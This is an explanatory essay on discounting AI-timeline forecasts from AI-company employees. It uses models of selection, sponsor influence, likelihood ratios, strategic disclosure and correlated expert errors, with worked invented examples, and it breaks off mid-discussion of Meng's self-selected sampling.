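# How far to discount sincere but selected experts, compared with sponsor-influenced ones

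## What is the difference between an expert who was selected and one who was influenced?

The experts people can consult often lean one way. This can happen through selection, when people who already held a view joined the group, stayed in it, or were noticed by whoever was choosing. It can also happen through influence, when pay, loyalty, pressure or some other incentive changes what a person says or believes. Judges have worried about both since the nineteenth century, because each side in a lawsuit hires its own experts. The same worry now applies to forecasts of artificial intelligence, since many of the people who know most about the technology work for the companies that sell it.

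Suppose a hundred employees of an AI company all say they expect AI to match or exceed people at most mental work within a few years. Forecasters call this expectation short timelines. The example is invented but plausible. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

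Selection could produce the unanimity without anyone distorting the truth. Someone who thinks AI will stall has little reason to apply to such a company, and even less reason to stay. Influence could also produce it. A sponsor is anyone who pays for, employs or retains an expert and gains from a particular answer. The company is these employees' sponsor, and it pays them partly in shares. If AI turns out to be a modest technology, the shares will be worth much less, and perhaps the employees' years of work will be too.

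### Would this person have said the same without the job?

An expert was selected rather than influenced if they would have made the same forecast without the job. Selection then explains why so many people who work in the same place share that forecast. If the expert would have made a different forecast without the job, the job influenced them.

A job can also change an expert's forecast by giving her evidence, and that is not influence in the sense used here. An engineer who tests unreleased models every day may, with good reason, shorten her timeline because she has seen things that outsiders have not. So the better question is whether, knowing everything she now knows, she would say the same if nobody paid her for it and no friendship or promotion depended on it. This question also leaves open a third possibility, that the hundred agree because they are right and well placed to see it,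 which can be true even if they were selected or influenced.

The answer is rarely a simple yes or no, so it helps to ask how much of a view comes from influence. In an invented example, experts in the wider field give, on average, a 30% chance of such AI arriving within five years, while the hundred employees say 65%. With the same knowledge but without the incentives, the employees would have said 50%. Influence then accounts for 15 points of the 35-point gap. The other 20 come from selection, plus whatever the employees know that the wider field does not.

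Nobody can observe the 50%, but what a person wrote before taking the job is a good substitute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 after about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he worked on how soon powerful AI might come and how dangerous it might be. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists the reports that he and his colleagues published in those years, including his own on the computing power of the human brain and on AI systems that seek power. If a forecast he makes today matches those reports, his new salary is a poor explanation for it. But Open Philanthropy may have influenced him too, since it was also his employer and had a team whose early hypotheses he recalls being summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

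Another substitute is to look at what people say after they give up the money. The researcher Jacob Coxon surrendered his Anthropic equity in order to leave (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*), and then warned publicly about the pressure on AI companies to race and cut corners. It is hard to accuse him of saying this for the shares. But he warned about recklessness and did not forecast dates, so his case bears on timelines only indirectly. Giving up equity also does not undo the influence of years of conversation with colleagues, and people who resign and talk to reporters are themselves a selected group.

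### Bernstein's three sources of bias

Bernstein (2008), in *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution*, uses the term "adversarial bias" for bias that arises because a party to a lawsuit hires experts to advance its cause. He identifies at least three sources of it: conscious bias, unconscious bias and selection bias.

Conscious bias is that of the "hired gun", who adapts an opinion to suit the lawyer who is paying. Bernstein thinks experts are more prone to it than ordinary witnesses, partly because ordinary witnesses are not paid to testify and can give opinions only about what they themselves perceived. Jurors may also assume that a scientist is neutral. The equivalent in the AI case is an employee who privately expects 2045 but tells the press 2030. This is probably the least likely explanation of the hundred answers, at least if the employees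 answered anonymously, because they would gain nothing from a lie that nobody could trace to them. It is a more serious possibility when an executive is talking to investors.

Experts can favour their employer unconsciously, without lying. Bernstein quotes the English judge Sir George Jessel, who in the 1870s described a "natural bias to do something serviceable for those who employ you". Bernstein's modern example is the forensic scientist in a government crime laboratory, who is part of the prosecution's team, relies heavily on subjective judgement, and is often evaluated by prosecutors. Much of this also applies at an AI company. Staff identify with the project, forecasts of when AI will outdo people are about as subjective as expert judgement gets, and managers decide on promotions.

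An expert can be influenced without money. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Washington Post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei leads the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff, and this output has established "a constellation of beliefs". An employee who sold all their shares would still have heard those talks.

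Selection bias, in Bernstein's usage, means that the experts a party retains are not a random sample of expert opinion. Lawyers pick them, in Jessel's words, "according as their opinion is known to incline". At a company, people do much of the selecting themselves by choosing where to work. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. People in that community already thought powerful AI was worth worrying about, so they were unlikely to think it was centuries away.

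The company also selects whom it hires. Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes people who remember being asked about putting the mission above the share price. One applicant was asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The question tests commitment to the mission rather than beliefs about AI timelines, though the two probably go together. This kind of selection can also influence what applicants say, because once they know which answer gets the offer, some who don't believe it will learn to give it. Axios notes that candidates are paying thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

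Bernstein's selection bias is therefore selection as defined above, and his conscious and unconscious bias are both influence. Eastman and Rix (2022), in *Bias in expert witness practice*, mention a scheme that adds a fourth category for the expert's position at trial. They also borrow a more useful distinction from lawn bowls, between a fixed bias, which always runs in one direction, and a variable bias, which depends on circumstances, such as whether the defence or the prosecution is giving the instructions. An expert whom a company hired for a belief they already held has a fixed bias and would lean the same way at a university, while an influenced expert has a variable bias and would lean differently for a different sponsor.

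### Sincerity is not accuracy

AI staff very likely believe their own forecasts, as people who defend those forecasts often point out. But their sincerity rules out only conscious bias, because the other two of Bernstein's three sources don't require anyone to say what they don't think.

His example is a disputed Picasso that forty-two of fifty qualified experts would call genuine and eight would call counterfeit. A lawyer who needs to show that it is counterfeit can find several honest witnesses among the eight. The other side will answer with several honest witnesses of its own, and the jury will think the question is close.

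Experts also cannot establish by introspection that they are free of bias. Eastman and Rix write that much bias is unconscious or psychologically denied, and they cite research in which forensic psychiatrists "wildly underestimate" the effects of their own conflicts of interest. An employee who says "the equity doesn't affect my views" may be sincere but unaware of its effect.

Selection and influence can also both affect the same sincere person. Suppose an engineer joined an AI company in 2022 believing there was a 50% chance that AI would outdo people at most mental work by 2035. That belief was part of why she applied and part of why the company wanted her. Since then she has worked among people who agree with her, read the chief executive's memos, and made a fortune on her shares. (By Nolan's account, Anthropic's market value closed its first day of public trading in November 2026 at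 about $1.76 trillion, before slipping towards $1 trillion.) She now puts the chance at 85%. Some of the rise reflects fast progress in AI, but some may reflect the influence of her colleagues and her shares. She could not say how much, and testing her honesty would not reveal it, because she sincerely believes the new figure.

Selection might make influence worse, because someone who arrives leaning one way hears few objections from colleagues who arrived leaning the same way. But it could also reduce influence, since a person who already holds the sponsor's view doesn't need to be persuaded, and people who would join even if the company's stock were worthless are less swayed by the stock. The mix of selection and influence also changes as a company grows. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and Axios reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer ones are joining for the right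 reasons. The counterfactual question could have different answers for someone who joined in 2021 and someone who joined last spring.

### Independence and the likelihood ratio

When there are a hundred experts, it also matters whether their forecasts are independent. Two forecasts are independent evidence if, given the truth, one expert's error does not predict the other's.

The words "given the truth" are necessary because two good thermometers in the same room agree without being dependent, since both respond to the temperature. They are dependent if the same factory set both of them two degrees too high, because anyone who discovers the error in one can guess the error in the other. Colleagues at an AI company resemble the thermometers from that factory. If one colleague's forecast turns out to have been ten years too early, most people would bet that another's was too early as well.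 Both selection and influence can cause such shared errors.

Courts use "independent" in another sense, for a witness who is free of the party that pays. But two professors with no sponsor are still statistically dependent if both took their forecast from the same paper.

How far a statement should move a listener depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. A statement with a ratio of 1 is no evidence. The listener's new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio. For example, a listener who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and a statement with a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

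The table uses invented numbers. The claim is that AI will outdo people at most mental work within five years. The listener initially gives this a 20% chance of being true, and each speaker says "yes, it will".

| Speaker | Chance of saying so if the claim is true | Chance of saying so if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside forecaster | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
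| AI company employee | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Employee who would say it regardless | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% |

The 80% in the table's middle row might be high because the company hires only believers or because it pays people to believe, but the listener ends at 23% either way. An expert's sincerity matters to the calculation only if it changes one of the two percentages, and a sincere believer who would have believed in any case does not change them. The cause does affect where to look for better evidence. If the job influenced the expert, what they wrote before taking it may help. If the company selected them for their views, those earlier writings will show the same lean, and the people worth asking are those who never applied.

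An employee who disagrees with the group tells the listener far more. With the same numbers, the employee in the middle row says "no, it won't" 5% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Hearing "no" therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by one quarter, which lowers the listener's probability from 20% to about 6%.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the experts' errors are independent. Multiplying the ratios of a hundred employees, at 1.19 each, would give combined odds of millions to one in favour of short timelines. Agreement among a hundred colleagues who talk to each other is much weaker evidence than that.

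### Three ways to discount a forecast

Discounting a forecast means reducing its effect, which can be done by shifting it, widening its uncertainty or giving it less weight. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an employee's best guess for such AI is 2030, with a likely range of 2028 to 2033.

Shifting means moving the forecast itself. If earlier forecasts from the same group were three years too early on average, the listener reads 2030 as 2033. This is meant to remove any effect of incentives as well as the tilt, which is the part of a forecast that comes from temperament or prior outlook rather than from evidence about the question. Shifting requires a measured error, with a direction and a size. A listener who adds ten years merely because they suspect AI staff are too eager may well end up further from the truth than the staff were.

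Widening keeps the guess at 2030 but stretches the range, perhaps to 2027–2045. It suits a listener who thinks the employee is overconfident, or who suspects a bias but doesn't know how large it is.

Lowering a forecast's weight makes it count less when it is averaged with others. If the employee says 2030 and an outside forecaster says 2042, an equal average gives 2036, while giving the employee only a quarter of the weight gives 2039. This kind of discount suits a large group of colleagues who mostly repeat one opinion, since they should not outvote a few outsiders just because there are more of them. The listener needs another estimate to give the remaining weight to, either someone else's forecast or the one they held before asking anyone.

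## What can a forecast tell you if only believers were there to make it?

Shifting a group's forecast helps only if the listener knows how far off the group is. When people joined because of what they already believed, that depends on how they came to join, and a small model makes this easier to see. Each person names the year in which they expect AI to outdo people at most mental work. That year is the sum of three parts:

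forecast = truth + tilt + error

The truth is the year in which it will happen. The tilt is the person's temperament and prior outlook, and the error is whatever they get wrong in reading the evidence. We assume that tilts and errors cancel out across everyone who has thought about the question, so that the average forecast is right. This assumption is generous, because the whole population may share a bias, perhaps because most people find it hard to picture a machine doing their job. If so, that bias shifts every figure below.

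In this invented example, the true date is 2050, and forecasts in the population form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 8 years, so about two thirds of people name a year between 2042 and 2058. The tenth of people with the earliest dates go to work in AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* supposes that real AI researchers select themselves in a similar way.

Everyone who joins expects AI before late 2039. The lowest tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations below the centre, so the joiners on average expect AI in 2036, which is 14 years too early. Their forecasts are also close together, with a standard deviation of only 3.3 years. Someone who polled a hundred of them and calculated the usual margin of error would report 2036, give or take eight months.

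The joiners need never have met. Selection alone made them agree, so their agreement is no sign that they are right.

Some of the joiners have a tilt toward early dates, and others happened to misread the evidence as pointing to early dates. If tilt has a standard deviation of 7 years and error makes up the rest of the spread, tilt accounts for about 11 of the 14 years and error for about 3. Going over the evidence together might remove the 3 years due to error but would leave the 11 due to tilt.

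Assuming that forecasts follow a bell curve exaggerates the problem when the true date is close, because nobody forecasts that AI will arrive in the past. If the true date is 2030, believers forecasting in 2026 can be at most four years too early.

### Two joining rules

So far, the tenth of people with the earliest forecasts have joined the field, whatever the true date. That roughly describes a field with a fixed number of jobs, which go to the keenest people. But people might instead join if their forecast falls before a fixed date, because they think a career in AI is worthwhile only if the technology will arrive soon enough. The table compares the two rules, with the fixed date set at late 2039 so that both select the same group when the true date is 2050.

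| True date | Average forecast if the earliest tenth joins | Average forecast if everyone below late 2039 joins | Share of people below late 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 2031 | 2034.9 | 26% |
| 2050 | 2036 | 2036.0 | 10% |
| 2055 | 2041 | 2036.7 | 2.8% |
| 2060 | 2046 | 2037.2 | 0.6% |

If the earliest tenth always joins, the group's average shifts by exactly as much as the truth does. A listener who knows about the selection can add 14 years and get the right answer every time. The group is as informative as an unselected one, even though every member is badly wrong.

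The 14-year shift depends on two numbers that a real listener would have to estimate. The correct shift would be 21 years if the population's spread were 12 years instead of 8, and 11 years if the earliest fifth joined instead of the earliest tenth.

The same correction fails when the joining date is fixed. If the true date is around 2050, making it one year later moves the group's average forecast by only about 0.17 years. Everyone's forecast moves a full year, but the members closest to the cut-off cross it and no longer join. They had the latest forecasts, so losing them pulls the average most of the way back. A listener who adds 14 years gets 2050 if the truth is 2050 and about 2051 if the truth is 2060, so she learns almost nothing about the true date from the group.

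The share of people who join does change, falling from 10% to 0.6% as the truth moves from 2050 to 2060. A listener who knows that share, the cut-off and the population's spread can work backwards to the truth. For example, if 2% of the people who looked at the question joined, the bell curve puts the cut-off 2.05 standard deviations, or about 16 years, below the centre. The cut-off is late 2039, so the truth is about 2056.

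This is a share of everyone who looked at the question, including those who were unconvinced, who are easy to miss. The forum post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes how this happens with a long argument for an unusual claim. Readers give up at different steps, each at the one that fails to convince them. The people left at the end accept the whole argument and feel secure in it, whether or not the claim is true.

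Suppose the argument has five steps, and that 90% of readers accept each step if the claim is true and 80% do if it is false. These figures are invented too. About 59% of readers then reach the end if the claim is true, and 33% if it is false. Those who reach the end all agree in both cases, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The only evidence is the share of readers who reach the end, which believers can't learn by polling one another.

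The forecasters may not realise how unusual their group is. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on when computers might have subjective experience, also asked participants to predict their own group's answers. The AI research and policy experts guessed that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. One possible explanation in the paper is that the survey attracted people with short timelines and that participants did not allow for this enough. If so, people in a selected group are poorly placed to judge how much its forecast should be adjusted.

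A better way to learn the share is to show the argument to people who did not go looking for it. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports a poll of this kind, which its organisers call "small and scrappy". They asked people how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven texts, including a control, and then asked again. The question was about danger, but the same design would work for timelines.

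Counting staff is a poor substitute because people also join for the pay, so a company could grow because more people believe in short timelines or because more people want the shares. Real companies probably also mix the two rules, since applicants decide whether AI is worth their time and the company then picks the keenest of them. How well a shift would work depends on that mix, which people outside the company are unlikely to know.

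### What people learn after they join

Both rules select people by what they believed before joining. Evidence they gain on the job comes later, so neither rule filters it out of the group's forecast.

Suppose every joiner spends a few years testing unreleased models, and the evidence they gather points, on average, to the true date. Each joiner then moves their forecast 30% of the way towards the date the evidence indicates. With the fixed joining date, the group's average forecast moves from 2036 to about 2040 if the true date is 2050, and from 2037 to 2044 if it is 2060. A ten-year difference in the true date now changes the group's average by almost four years, compared with about one year when they joined. If the tenth with the earliest forecasts always joins, the average still moves one for one with the true date, as it did before.

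A believer's change of mind can therefore be more informative than the belief. In the example, the average joiner revises by about 4 years, which is 30% of the distance to the truth, so someone who knew that percentage could work out the truth from the revisions alone. Joiners selected for early dates from a population that is right on average should, on average, revise towards later dates. If AI staff revise towards earlier dates instead, one explanation is that the evidence inside is even stronger than they expected, and another is influence.

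People who leave complicate this, because their departure selects for believers a second time. If members quit once their forecast passes late 2039, more than half of the joiners in the 2050 example will quit, and anyone who surveys the remaining staff will find a group that still expects AI before 2040. A fair measure of what members learned after joining has to include those who left.

Experience on the job also seems to leave much of people's original bias in place. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) examined how well behavioural scientists forecast the effects of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The results were consistent with scientists learning from experience, but even the most experienced overestimated how well nudges work, and their remaining bias was larger than the gap between them and novices. The paper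 suggests that selection bias and motivated reasoning, among other forces, may compete with experience. This is only one field, but it gives little reason to hope that a few years at an AI company will correct a bias.

### Optimism without an optimistic temperament

In the model, the people who join already lean towards early dates. But people can end up overoptimistic about their own work even without a general leaning towards optimism, as the economist Eric Van den Steen showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004). He considers rational people who start from different beliefs and each choose the action that looks most likely to succeed. They each overestimate some actions and underestimate others, but they are more likely to choose an action they overestimated, because the overestimate helped make it look best.

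*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how large this effect can be. If someone chooses among three equally good options using estimates that are right on average, the option she picks will look better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of her estimation errors. With thirty options, the figure is about 2.

The same arithmetic applies to careers. In an invented example, a graduate is choosing between AI, fusion power and anti-ageing medicine, which will all succeed in the same year. Her guess about each is as likely to be too late as too early, with a standard deviation of 8 years. If she joins the field she expects to succeed soonest, her guess about that field will be about 7 years too early on average. Graduates with different guesses will join the other fields and make the same average error. Each field fills up with people who overrate it, although nobody in the example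 is optimistic about technology in general.

Someone who knows about this effect could correct for it by lowering her estimate of whatever she chose, but Van den Steen's agents see nothing to correct, because they start with different beliefs and each regards her own as correct. Only an outsider with other beliefs would call her overoptimistic, and the outsider might be wrong. The result concerns the average person who chooses this way, but a particular engineer may have joined AI because she understood it better than anyone else did.

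The same mechanism makes people slow to learn. In the 2004 paper, people credit success to their own choice of action and blame failure on outside causes. Van den Steen's earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), also discusses how such biases hinder learning. An AI researcher who expected a breakthrough by 2024 and didn't get it may blame a shortage of chips and keep the same view of the technology. If many researchers do this, their forecasts will reflect less of the evidence from inside the job than the 30% in the example above.

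People in this position also tend to be overconfident. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, a related paper by Van den Steen, starts from the fact that people misjudge how precise their sources of information are. They give extra weight to the sources whose precision they overestimate, so their final estimate seems more precise to them than it is. This tends to get worse as they receive more data. When an insider has a lot of private evidence, readers may therefore need to widen the range of the forecast as well as shift its date.

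### When influence bends the statement

Influence needs a different equation, because the listener no longer hears the forecast itself:

statement = belief + bend

The bend is the gap that pay, loyalty or pressure creates between an expert's forecast and her belief. If she distorts her view unconsciously, "belief" here means what she would have believed without the incentive.

A bend of known size does no harm to the listener. If a salesman always promises delivery two weeks early, his customers add two weeks. Nguyen (2015), in lecture slides called *Reporting Bias*, works through a more careful version that the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia published in 2000. A manager sees her firm's earnings and reports a figure that she may have bent. She benefits from moving the share price, but larger bends cost her more. Investors know all this except for how much she wants to move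 the price, and in which direction. For each extra dollar of reported earnings, the share price then moves by an amount β:

β = V / (V + N + (β/c)² × U)

V is the variance of the firm's true value, N is the variance of the noise in what the manager sees, and c measures how much she loses by bending the report. U is the investors' uncertainty about her motive, also measured as a variance. β appears on both sides because a manager has more reason to bend a report that investors trust.

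The formula for β does not include the average strength of her motive. If U is zero, β is the same as for an honest manager, however greedy she is, because investors subtract the bias. She still biases the report, even knowing this, because an unbiased one would look like bad news. If U is large, investors can correct only for the average bias and have to treat the rest as noise. For illustration, with V and c set to 1 and N to 0, β is 1 when U is 0, 0.59 when U is 2, and 0.39 when U is 10.

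Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, in *How uncertain is the market about managers' reporting objectives?*, estimated this uncertainty from companies' earnings, share prices and later corrections to their accounts. They conclude that it is generally small, partly because companies have to disclose so much about how they pay executives. Even so, they estimate that it causes a substantial loss of information, between about half and one standard deviation of the true surprise in earnings. People listening to AI staff usually have less information. They may know that an employee holds shares, but not how many, or how much the shares affect what she thinks. They also have no equivalent of corrected accounts for a forecast about 2035.

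People at one company have similar shares and the same chief executive, so much of their bend is probably common to all of them, and asking more employees would not average that part out. Suppose that a hundred people's beliefs are independent and right on average, with a standard deviation of 8 years. Their average will typically be off by 0.8 years. If they also share a bend that the listener knows only to within about 4 years either way, the average will typically be off by 4.1 years, and asking a million people would reduce that only to 4.0. This shared bias comes on top of any correlation that colleagues' conversations create.

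At the extreme, a statement is scripted and doesn't depend on belief at all, so its likelihood ratio is 1. *The Bottom Line*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines the owner of a box hiring someone to argue that it contains a diamond. The arguer chooses the conclusion before looking at any evidence, so that conclusion is "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid".

Even the possibility that an employer scripted a forecast can make it much weaker evidence. The outside forecaster in the previous section's example said "yes" 60% of the time if the claim was true and 20% if it was false. If there is an even chance that an employer scripted the "yes", those figures become 80% and 60%, and the ratio between them drops from 3 to 1.33. At a 90% chance of a script, the ratio is 1.04.

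A scripted conclusion can still come with useful evidence, since good arguments are usually harder to find for something false. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, supposes that the law forbids the arguer to say anything untrue but lets him leave things out. The arguer mentions that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. The listener can believe him about the stamp and still wonder what else he saw on the box.

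### Advisers who want the same thing but expect something different

A sincere believer may leave out evidence too. In *Opinions as Incentives*, the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik (2009) model an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants and differs from her only in what he expects to be true. He decides how hard to look for evidence and then whether to show her what he found. He can hide evidence but not fake it, and she knows how far his opinion differs from hers.

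Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the listener expects AI in 2045 and the adviser expects it in 2035. Each treats their own guess as uncertain by 10 years. Both want the listener's final forecast to be as close to the truth as possible, and they penalize a miss by the square of its size. The adviser can look for a piece of evidence that is also typically off by 10 years, so both would give it the same weight as their old opinion.

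An adviser who agreed with her would search only to reduce their uncertainty. Good evidence would cut the expected squared error from 100 to 50. The adviser who expects 2035 has an additional reason to search, which Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive. He thinks she is off by ten years and that evidence will probably bring her halfway to his view, so he expects it to reduce her squared error by a further 75. His incentive to search is therefore 125, compared with 50 for the adviser who agrees with her, even if she will see whatever he finds.

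The trouble comes when only he sees the result. Suppose he finds evidence that points to 2055. It moves his own estimate from 2035 to 2045, which is what she already believes. Showing it to her would move her to 2050, so he thinks he helps her by keeping quiet. If the evidence had pointed to 2080, he would have shown it to her, because it would have convinced even him that 2045 was much too early.

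She can work this out, so she treats silence as a sign that he may have found something inconvenient. If she thinks there was an even chance that he would find evidence, his silence should move her forecast about a year and a half later, to the middle of 2046. In that case he hides evidence pointing to dates between about 2048 and 2068 and shows everything else. Her suspicion also hurts him when he has found nothing, which gives him another reason to search hard enough to have something to show.

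Che and Kartik prove that a listener who can choose her adviser does better with one who disagrees slightly than with one who agrees completely. A small disagreement makes the adviser search noticeably harder for evidence and hide very little of it. But this benefit depends on the adviser having someone to persuade. An engineer who expects AI by 2030 has no motive to persuade a manager who expects the same, so a company full of believers may examine its own timelines less carefully than it would with a sceptic in charge.

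An adviser can also share the listener's opinion but want her to reach a different answer, as a sponsor's expert might. In the example, suppose an adviser agrees with her about the evidence but wants her forecast to be five years too early. If this adviser and the sincere believer search equally hard, they will hide the same findings, so listeners could not tell them apart by what they disclose.

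The two kinds of adviser differ in how hard they search. An adviser with an interest agrees with the person he advises about where the evidence will probably point, so he does not expect it to move her his way. If she will see the result anyway, his incentive to search is 50, the same as for an adviser with no interest. If he can hide the result, he searches somewhat harder to avoid her suspicion. But when his conflict of interest is small, she does not reliably gain from the extra searching, because he also hides more.

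Selected experts should also become more forthcoming as the evidence about AI improves, while influenced ones may not. If the evidence is so good that everyone gives it nine tenths of the weight, the ten-year difference of opinion shrinks to one year once the evidence arrives, so the believer has little reason to hide it. The adviser with an interest still wants the person being advised to be five years too early.

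Many AI employees have both the opinion and the interest. Che and Kartik call an adviser a zealot if he believes the evidence will support what he already wants. With a ten-year difference of opinion and a five-year interest in the same direction, his incentive to search rises to 175, the highest in the example. But the range of dates he would hide is also twice as wide as the believer's. His evidence for an early date may well be useful, but a listener should also ask him directly what he has seen that points to a later one.

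## How many independent opinions are a hundred like-minded colleagues worth?

After questioning one AI employee, a listener can question ninety-nine colleagues. How much they add depends on the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one person's error gives no hint of another's, and 1 if everyone is wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

The effective number of opinions is how many fully independent forecasts would be as informative as the whole correlated group. To calculate it, suppose that n colleagues are equally accurate. Each person's error is zero on average and has variance s² (the square of its standard deviation), and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the group's average then contains n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each pair counted both ways, all divided by n²:

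variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent people would have a variance of s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred colleagues are worth about 9 independent opinions if r is 0.1, and about 3 if r is 0.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
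| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

No matter how many colleagues the listener asks, their opinions are worth at most 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two colleagues' errors, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. If r is 0.3, the first ten colleagues are worth 2.7 independent opinions, and the next ninety add about half an opinion in total.

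According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) asked how many independent experts would leave someone with the same uncertainty as a group of equally correlated experts. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, they found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. The answer surprised people in the field enough that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) offered a geometrical explanation in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*. They describe what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

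The formula applies to the previous section's example of a shared bend, in which a hundred people each had an individual error of about 8 years, plus a common bend that the listener knew only to within about 4 years. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2, so the hundred people are worth about 5 independent opinions.

The formula also gives a rough way to combine the opinions of the hundred employees, each of which had a likelihood ratio of 1.19. Multiplying all hundred ratios gave odds of millions to one. If the listener multiplies only as many ratios as there are effective opinions, her probability rises from 20% to about 55% when r is 0.1, and to about 30% when r is 0.3.

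Real colleagues are not all equally correlated, but the formula still works for a simple average if they are equally accurate and r is the mean correlation over all pairs. Suppose a company has ten teams of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between teammates and 0.1 between people in different teams. Together, the hundred are worth 6.9 independent opinions. A group of ten with one person from each team would be worth 5.3, so the other ninety add only 1.6.

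### Where the correlation comes from

Colleagues who have read the same papers will share whatever is misleading in them. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions are dependent for this reason. In an invented example, each of a hundred employees has seen the same nine public test results and one private result, all equally noisy, and forecasts the average of the ten. Any two of their forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, and all hundred together are worth about 1.1 independent opinions.

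But a listener in this position can do much better by asking each employee for their private result than by averaging the forecasts. She will then have 109 results to work with, whereas the average forecast is only about as accurate as 11 results. Where shared evidence causes the correlation, she should ask people what they alone have seen, as well as what they conclude.

People with the same training make the same mistakes, even if they have never met. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, imagines that millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one person, Dawn, goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The millions say a particular chicken is male and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker should be undecided, because the millions all applied one method to one chicken, so they were bound to agree. AI forecasters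 who all extrapolate the same trend in computing power are in a similar position, although they apply the method less uniformly.

Selection creates correlation in a less obvious way. In the previous section's model, the estimates of people who joined AI were 14 years too early on average, but their errors varied independently around that average. A listener who knew the exact shift could correct for it and would have a hundred independent opinions.

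In practice she has to guess the shift, and a wrong guess adds the same error to all hundred forecasts. Suppose she knows the right shift only to within about 4 years. The joiners differ from one another by only about 3.3 years, so most of the error left after her correction is shared. The correlation between their errors is about 0.6, which makes the hundred joiners worth 1.7 independent opinions.

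Selection also explains some of the shared training, since a company may hire from a few university departments or from one community with its own way of thinking about AI. It determines who takes part in conversations at work, but it does not create those conversations or the evidence that people gather on the job.

### Neighbours who traded alike at Google

When colleagues who talk to each other agree, they may have influenced each other, or they may have sought each other out because they already agreed. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, had unusually good data for distinguishing these explanations. Google opened prediction markets to its employees in 2005. In a typical market, employees predicted how many users Gmail would have by trading securities that paid out if a particular answer was right. They used an artificial currency,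 which Google converted into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. The study covers 1,463 traders and 70,706 trades up to September 2007.

For each trade, the researchers tested whether the existing holdings of people sitting nearby predicted who would buy and who would sell. A colleague ten feet away who was betting on an outcome made an employee 12–20% more likely to take the same side. The correlation weakened with distance along a floor, and employees on different floors of a building traded no more alike than employees in different cities. A five-foot partition between two desks made no difference. Professional contacts also traded alike, though such ties mattered less than distance, and friendship was not a strong predictor.

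Google moved its US staff to new desks about every 90 days, which let the researchers check whether the company was seating like-minded people together. If it had been, employees would already have traded like the people they were going to sit beside three months later. They barely did, but they traded like their current neighbours and like the people who had sat near them three months before. That is good evidence that sitting together caused the agreement.

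The study doesn't provide a value of r for the formula, because it measured what people bet on rather than how wrong they were, and neighbours who share correct information will also trade alike. Many of the questions were peripheral to the traders' jobs, which the researchers suggest may be why desk location mattered so much more than working relationships. AI timelines are closer to the daily work of AI staff, so opinions about them probably spread further than ten feet, through meetings and memos too.

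### Samples that select themselves

A listener who surveys a company, or a whole field, hears only from the people who answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows how much damage this can do. The gap between a sample's average and the population's average is always exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, f is the share of the population that responds, and ρ is the correlation across the population between responding and the answer a person would give. ρ differs from r, which compares two experts' errors. In a random sample ρ is zero apart from chance, because a person's answer doesn't affect whether they are included.

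A random sample of m people from a large population typically misses by σ / √m. Setting this equal to the error above gives the number of random respondents that a self-selected sample is worth:

m ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey and the actual result, he estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. He then imagines a pollster who hears from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With f at 0.01 and ρ at −0.005, m is about 400.

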